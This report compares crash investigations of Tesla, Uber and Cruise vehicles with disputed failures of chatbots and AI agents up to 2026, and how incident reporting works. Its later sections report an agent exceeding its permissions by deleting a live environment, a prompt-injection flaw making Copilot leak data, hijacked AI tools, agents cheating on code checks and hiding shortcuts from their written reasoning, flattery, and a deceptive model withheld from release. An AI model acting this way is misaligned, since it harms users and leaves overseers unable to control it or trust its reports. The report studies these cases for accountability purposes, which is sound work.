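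In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, to strengthen their checks on driver attention. The fix was a software update, and owners could keep using Autopilot. The following April NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation and opened another into whether the fix had worked, because crashes had continued. As with Audi's shift lock, the agency treated a design as defective because it made human mistakes more likely, although no part had broken.

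NHTSA's inquiries into FSD are about the software's own driving. One, begun in 2024, concerns crashes in fog and other poor visibility, where the system may not have warned drivers to take over. NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars in March 2026, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Another, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas using FSD reportedly broke traffic laws. Those incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to the Associated Press.

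The agency also sends teams to individual crashes. Reuters counted nearly 50 such special investigations since 2016 of Tesla crashes that the agency believed to involve driver assistance, with about two dozen deaths reported. Like the death tolls in the Toyota scare, this count includes crashes whose suspected cause has not been confirmed, though people often quote the deaths as caused by Autopilot. Katy is in the count because of what Butler told police, and it will stay there even if the NTSB concludes that the software played no part.

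### Tempe: a paid supervisor

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator employed to monitor it from behind the wheel, was alone in the car and had a television show streaming on her phone.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 300 feet away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact,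 then waited one second because Uber had built in a delay to keep the car from braking at false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator was the only safeguard left, and Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to adequately counter their inattention when watching a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors.

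Prosecutors treated the company and the operator very differently. In 2019 they announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Fortune (2022) mentioned the Vasquez case when it reported that California prosecutors had brought felony charges against a Tesla owner whose car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people. Butler is therefore at least the third driver to face such charges, although the Marquette University Law School commentary overlooks Vasquez and counts him as the second. The commentary calls the use of criminal law a welcome development, which is easier to accept for an owner who chose to look away than for an employee whose employer had removed the other safeguards.

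Uber stopped all its road tests within a day of the crash, and Arizona's governor then barred it from testing in the state. It closed its Arizona operation, resumed road tests in Pittsburgh that December with two people in each car, and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. The crash and the practices it exposed caused this damage. Uber did not hide the facts, and it settled with Herzberg's family within days.

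### San Francisco: an empty driver's seat

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had no driver to blame for a crash in downtown San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before stopping. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to clear the roadway after a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

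Cruise could have blamed another driver for the first impact, largely with reason, but the dragging was Cruise's own fault. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise staff met regulators that day and planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof of a plan to deceive. Exponent, which had defended Toyota's electronics, did the technical analysis.

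On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented them. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road everywhere and recalled all 950 to change the software. It lost its chief executive in November and about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it paid $1.5 million for giving NHTSA incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, under a deferred prosecution agreement like the one Toyota had made over its hidden pedal defects. That December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the cost and the competition, so the crash was not the only reason, but by then Cruise had lost a year of driving while its rivals continued.

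The software fix was small and quick. If the company had described the dragging on the first morning, it would plausibly have faced a recall and perhaps a short suspension, though nobody can test that.

| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 | San Francisco, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | A paid operator, alone | The car's owner | Nobody in the car |
| Who answered for it | The operator, in criminal court | The owner, with a fine and a settlement; Tesla, with a $243 million verdict now on appeal | The company, with fines and a lost permit |
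| Change on the road | Tests stopped for nine months; Uber left Arizona and later sold the unit | Autopilot stayed in use; a 2023 recall added attention checks | Permits suspended, 950 cars recalled, service never fully restored |
| Main source of the damage | The crash and the company's safety practices | The crash; the data dispute may have raised the award | The handling |

### Whom people blame

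Vasquez's case is a standard example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and from Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 and left a confused crew to fly by hand. In both cases, much of the public blame fell on operators who had only limited control over a complicated system.

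The concept applies only when a person's blame exceeds their control, so it doesn't fit every case in which a human takes the blame. Vasquez neglected her only task, but Uber had designed the car so that her lapse was fatal. If the data are right, Butler had more control over his car than he admitted. McGee's case is partly the reverse, because he was mostly at fault but paid a $1,000 fine, while the jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

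*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people tend to blame the human. Participants read short stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the driver in charge was doing fine until the other took over and caused the crash. In others, the driver in charge was about to hit the pedestrian and the other failed to step in, so both had erred. When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash was of this second kind. The paper concludes that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries may be a poor way to set safety standards for them.

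A study by Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) came even closer to Elish's idea. It asked people to assign responsibility for crashes of partly automated cars in which the driver had little chance to take over in time. Participants recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation*, ran four experiments with about a thousand people in all, using crashes caused by either the automation or the human driver. Participants judged the crash more harshly when the automation had caused it, blamed the automation and its makers more, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Liu and Du traced part of this effect to the stronger negative feelings that automation-caused crashes aroused. These results conflict with the 2020 study, which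 found that people treated human and machine much alike in comparable stories where only one driver erred. The findings may differ partly because Liu and Du also asked about the makers, and it is easier to be angry at a company than at software.

*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied crashes in which a fully autonomous car was not at fault. Participants still held the car's maker more liable than they held a human driver in the same position, apparently because a driverless car is unusual, which led them to imagine how the crash might have gone without it. Cruise faced a crash that began similarly, with a human driver hitting the pedestrian first. But Cruise's car then dragged her and its staff failed to disclose this, so the company's fate is not a clean test of the effect.

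The results are easier to reconcile if blame depends on how much a human was involved. It would then fall mostly on a person in the driver's seat who should have been watching, and on the company if the seat was empty. The Florida jury's verdict fits this pattern, with 67 percent of the blame assigned to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. The $200 million in punitive damages does not, unless the jurors were punishing something other than the crash, such as the marketing or the missing data.

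Participants in all of these experiments also learn who made the mistake. Newspaper readers in June 2026 had only competing accounts. They first heard of a rogue Tesla, and within days Tesla said that the driver had floored the accelerator. The NTSB confirmed this nearly four weeks after the crash. None of these studies measured how many readers changed their minds.

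## Failures of chatbots and AI agents, 2023–2026

In Katy, the NTSB could check the driver's story against a crash recorder and cameras. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, or an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands and changing files) destroys something it was supposed to repair, the company that made or used the software usually investigates and decides how much to publish. A computer can store every instruction the software received and every command it issued, which should make these failures easier to explain than a runaway car. But outsiders seldom see those records, and people often argue about the cause without them.

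### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a bill-tracking service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused the outage by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never released its internal report, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes.

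Amazon replied a day later that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that the newspaper's report of a second outage was false.

The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested. The newspaper's sources also said that a human error had given Kiro too much access. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but this time it was working with its operator's permissions. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro had deleted the environment. Either narrower permissions or a different action by Kiro would have prevented the outage, and the two sides were arguing about which failure to call the cause.

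Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo replied that in this case an AI agent had made it. To judge between these positions, one would need to know how often engineers and the agent each make this mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer with those permissions would wrongly delete a live environment once in 10,000 such tasks, and the agent once in 500. The agent would then make an outage 20 times as likely, and calling the outage "user error" would hide most of the risk. If the two rates were equal, it would be fair to call the AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon could estimate the agent's real rate by giving Kiro the same task several hundred times in a copy of the environment, but it has not published such a test.

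According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it takes any action, and that users choose which actions it may take. If so, someone either approved the deletion or had earlier told Kiro not to ask. Knowingly approving a request to delete an environment would be a bad decision, but an engineer who had given general permission weeks before may not have known there was a decision to make. Kiro's log would probably show which happened.

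Amazon then required a second person's review for access to live systems. Like Audi's shift lock, this requirement helps whichever explanation is right. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, sets out both accounts.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. On November 2, before Binance had explained how the thieves got in, Roberts (2026) warned in the Fortune article *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that AI would soon make such attacks worse.

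Binance published its account the next day. The attackers had gained access over several months by staging sham job interviews, altering a tool that developers used and taking over some of Binance's own AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reported that Binance had since rebuilt systems and canceled credentials tied to the affected engineers. Two days later, Landymore (2026), in the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, attributed the hack to employees "vibe coding", or letting AI write software from loose instructions.

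The security executive Ori Segal gave a narrower explanation in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. In his view, only the hijacked AI tool was new, and the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. This fits Binance's account better than the vibe-coding headline does, since thieves were using fake recruiters and tampered software long before companies had AI agents. But the newest step in an attack isn't necessarily the most important. Binance might have stopped the theft at the job interviews or at the tampered tool, and the attackers might have found another way in without the AI tool.

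"Hijacked" can also mean two different things. A thief may steal an engineer's login and misuse an AI tool that is working as designed, in which case the company needs to protect its logins. Or a thief may hide instructions in a document that the tool will read and get the tool to follow them, which security researchers call prompt injection. This exploits a weakness in the tool itself, so the company needs to change the tool or limit what it can reach.

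Outsiders often can't tell which weakness an attacker used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but its public notices left out the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had followed it for some other reason.

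### Seven chatbots and the voting questions

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a consulting firm tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October, covering 63 close races. According to the nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote in a sample from October were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

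McQue (2026) covered the results for National Public Radio on November 2 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman objected that the testers had reached Claude partly through its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, so some safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

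Aciman's objection is technically sound. On the web, a company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, to every conversation. The company may also let the chatbot search for current information. Developers who use the API may get neither unless they add them. But Aciman did not claim that the safeguards would have corrected a wrong registration deadline, and Anthropic could have checked by putting the same questions to the web and API versions.

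The testers' reply is hard to assess because their comparison was internal. If Claude gave wrong answers a third of the time through the API and a fifth of the time on the web, testers would need about 170 graded answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 30 answers from each, the two could easily look "comparable" despite that difference. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's instructions on the web to improve its answers to people asking for voting advice, so a later test might not reproduce what voters saw in October.

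Aciman also said that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude. That figure is relevant to a separate NPR test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to consider after reporters pressed them, but it has little bearing on wrong deadlines. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts conversations about elections or voting at about 0.51 percent, roughly 50 times that share.

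Election experts rated half of the answers from five AI models inaccurate in a test described in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024). The testers acknowledged that the developer interfaces they used do not always give the same answers as the web versions. In May 2026 another group, Forum AI, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). These results don't show a trend, because each group chose its own questions, models and grading rules. Answers can also differ between users, as Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, so a single answer is weak evidence of what other voters were told.

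### Deaths and chat logs

Families have also blamed chatbots for suicides, and some have sued. In 2023 a Belgian widow publicly blamed one for her husband's death. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, 16, who had confided in ChatGPT for months.

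Unlike the drivers in the older car cases, the Raines had a written record, because they found the conversations on their son's phone. They allege in their complaint that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that he got around its safeguards. All of these statements could be true, since both sides are selecting from the same long record.

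Even the complete record can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some of them will die whatever ChatGPT writes, so a death after long conversations does not prove that the chatbot caused it. But if a chatbot raised the risk even slightly for so many people, it could contribute to many deaths without anyone being able to prove it in any one case. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of the chatbot or no chatbot.

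Courts can judge the design without answering that question. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided the case.

Both companies changed their products. Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia's suit became public, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. Others can test for this fault by sending a chatbot the same message at the start of a conversation and again after several hundred exchanges.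 But in February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT, so an expert would need OpenAI's help to repeat his conversations under the same conditions.

### What an explanation requires

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. Some lie in the system, such as its training or system prompt. Others lie in the circumstances, such as a vague task or a web page with hidden instructions. The rest are errors in carrying out the task, such as overlooking a warning or misreading a request. Several causes can contribute to the same failure, and an investigator needs different records to check each.

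| Evidence | What it can reveal | Why investigators often lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether a recent change introduced the fault | Companies update and withdraw models |
| Full log of inputs, actions and tool responses | Whether the agent received a hidden instruction or missed an error message | Companies delete logs, which also contain private data |
| Instructions and permissions | Whether somebody allowed the action | Companies keep system prompts secret, and customers set many of the permissions |
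| Repeated runs | How often the failure happens | They require all of the above, plus access to the model |

Two episodes from 2025 show why a chatbot's version and instructions matter. In April, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial separately. In May, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because someone had changed its system prompt. Testing the same model without that prompt would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

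Logs may not last long enough for an investigation. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers arrange for no storage. These arrangements protect people's privacy, but they can destroy the only record of a failure. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an incident needs investigation, or when agents do risky work such as handling money.

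Investigators need to repeat runs because a language model's output depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of 50. An investigator who repeats the task ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. He would need 149 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. A tester who tries a thousand questions and publishes the one terrible answer has shown that the failure can happen, but not how often.

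Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an investigator will naturally read that text first. The text is useful. In one test, an OpenAI agent wrote down its plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. But the text can also leave out what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so an investigator who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed more than one in three.

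Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the commands a model issued and the files it changed than to its written reasoning. That reasoning is more like a driver's statement than crash recorder data, and it can mislead even when nobody has lied.

### Who collects reports

The public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports, so the number of incidents they list depends on what journalists cover, as the number of complaints about the Audi did. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news media, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from anyone.

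*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and 2026. A generative AI system acted in 336 of them and caused actual harm in 81 of those, or 24 percent. According to the paper, this share does not measure the risk of using agents, because many records come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness before anyone was hurt.

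Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents. The European and Californian deadlines below come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Scheme | What companies report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
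| California's SB 53 | Certain thefts of a model, loss of control that injures or kills, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Paris Call | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

As of December 2026, California's law has been in force for almost a year. The EU has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration, on November 9. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

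California's law probably would not have required a report in any of the four disputes. Nobody was hurt in the Kiro outage, and a wrong registration deadline isn't a catastrophe. The Binance theft far exceeded the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss, but a theft counts only if an advanced model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, and people planned this one. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot does not fit the law's category of losing control of a model. The EU's definition covers deaths to which a system "directly or indirectly" led, but the families and companies dispute whether the chatbots led to the suicides.

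Companies also know about failures that did no harm. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from such near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, so a company that relies only on its monitors will miss many.

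Californians learn little from the AI incident reports their state receives. Companies and members of the public submit them confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A report must state the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved an advanced model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Those details would tell officials that something happened but not why. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish its first summary in 2027, CalMatters (2025) reported.

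### Who would investigate

Ezell and colleagues compare the three groups that could examine such failures. Volunteers who run databases don't have access to the companies' logs. Companies have little incentive to publish embarrassing results, and nobody checks their analysis. Governments can demand the information but may lack the expertise to use it. NHTSA, for example, needed NASA to read Toyota's code. European rules already call for companies to analyze the causes, so the company under suspicion investigates itself first.

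The paper therefore proposes that governments create secure reporting channels, build up technical staff, and require companies to keep important records, and that the public see at least some of the results. It does not propose a particular agency, but the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since 2016 for a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. The United States has not created one. Such a board would be useful even without the power to order changes, as the NTSB is with cars. It would need a legal right to the logs, because a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to withhold them.

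### Public alarm and private tests

A company's own tests can stop a failure before it reaches the public. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

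However, tests find only the problems testers look for. OpenAI's 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users had also gone through testing. Users complained as soon as they had it, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The users were right, and their complaints worked quickly because anyone could open ChatGPT and see the problem.

Public alarm has also changed rules. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, "facing alarm over rogue AI incidents", ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order revived the idea of a "kill switch", which he had vetoed as part of a bill in 2024. On November 18 his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi and her co-authors at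 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out its AI law will matter elsewhere.

Some changes come from government action rather than from tests or public alarm. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government placed export controls on them. The government acted because of a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported to it, according to Techdirt.

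A company can best explain the failures it finds in its own tests, because it has the exact version and the logs and can rerun the test. Outsiders have to trust the company's summary. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem by disclosing six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. But a company that discloses its failures may look more dangerous than one that doesn't, so voluntary disclosure is a poor way to compare companies.

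Americans use AI widely but are wary of it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a 2026 Pew survey, about half reported using chatbots. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 21 percent had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers can't show whether the Binance theft or the families' lawsuits changed anyone's mind.
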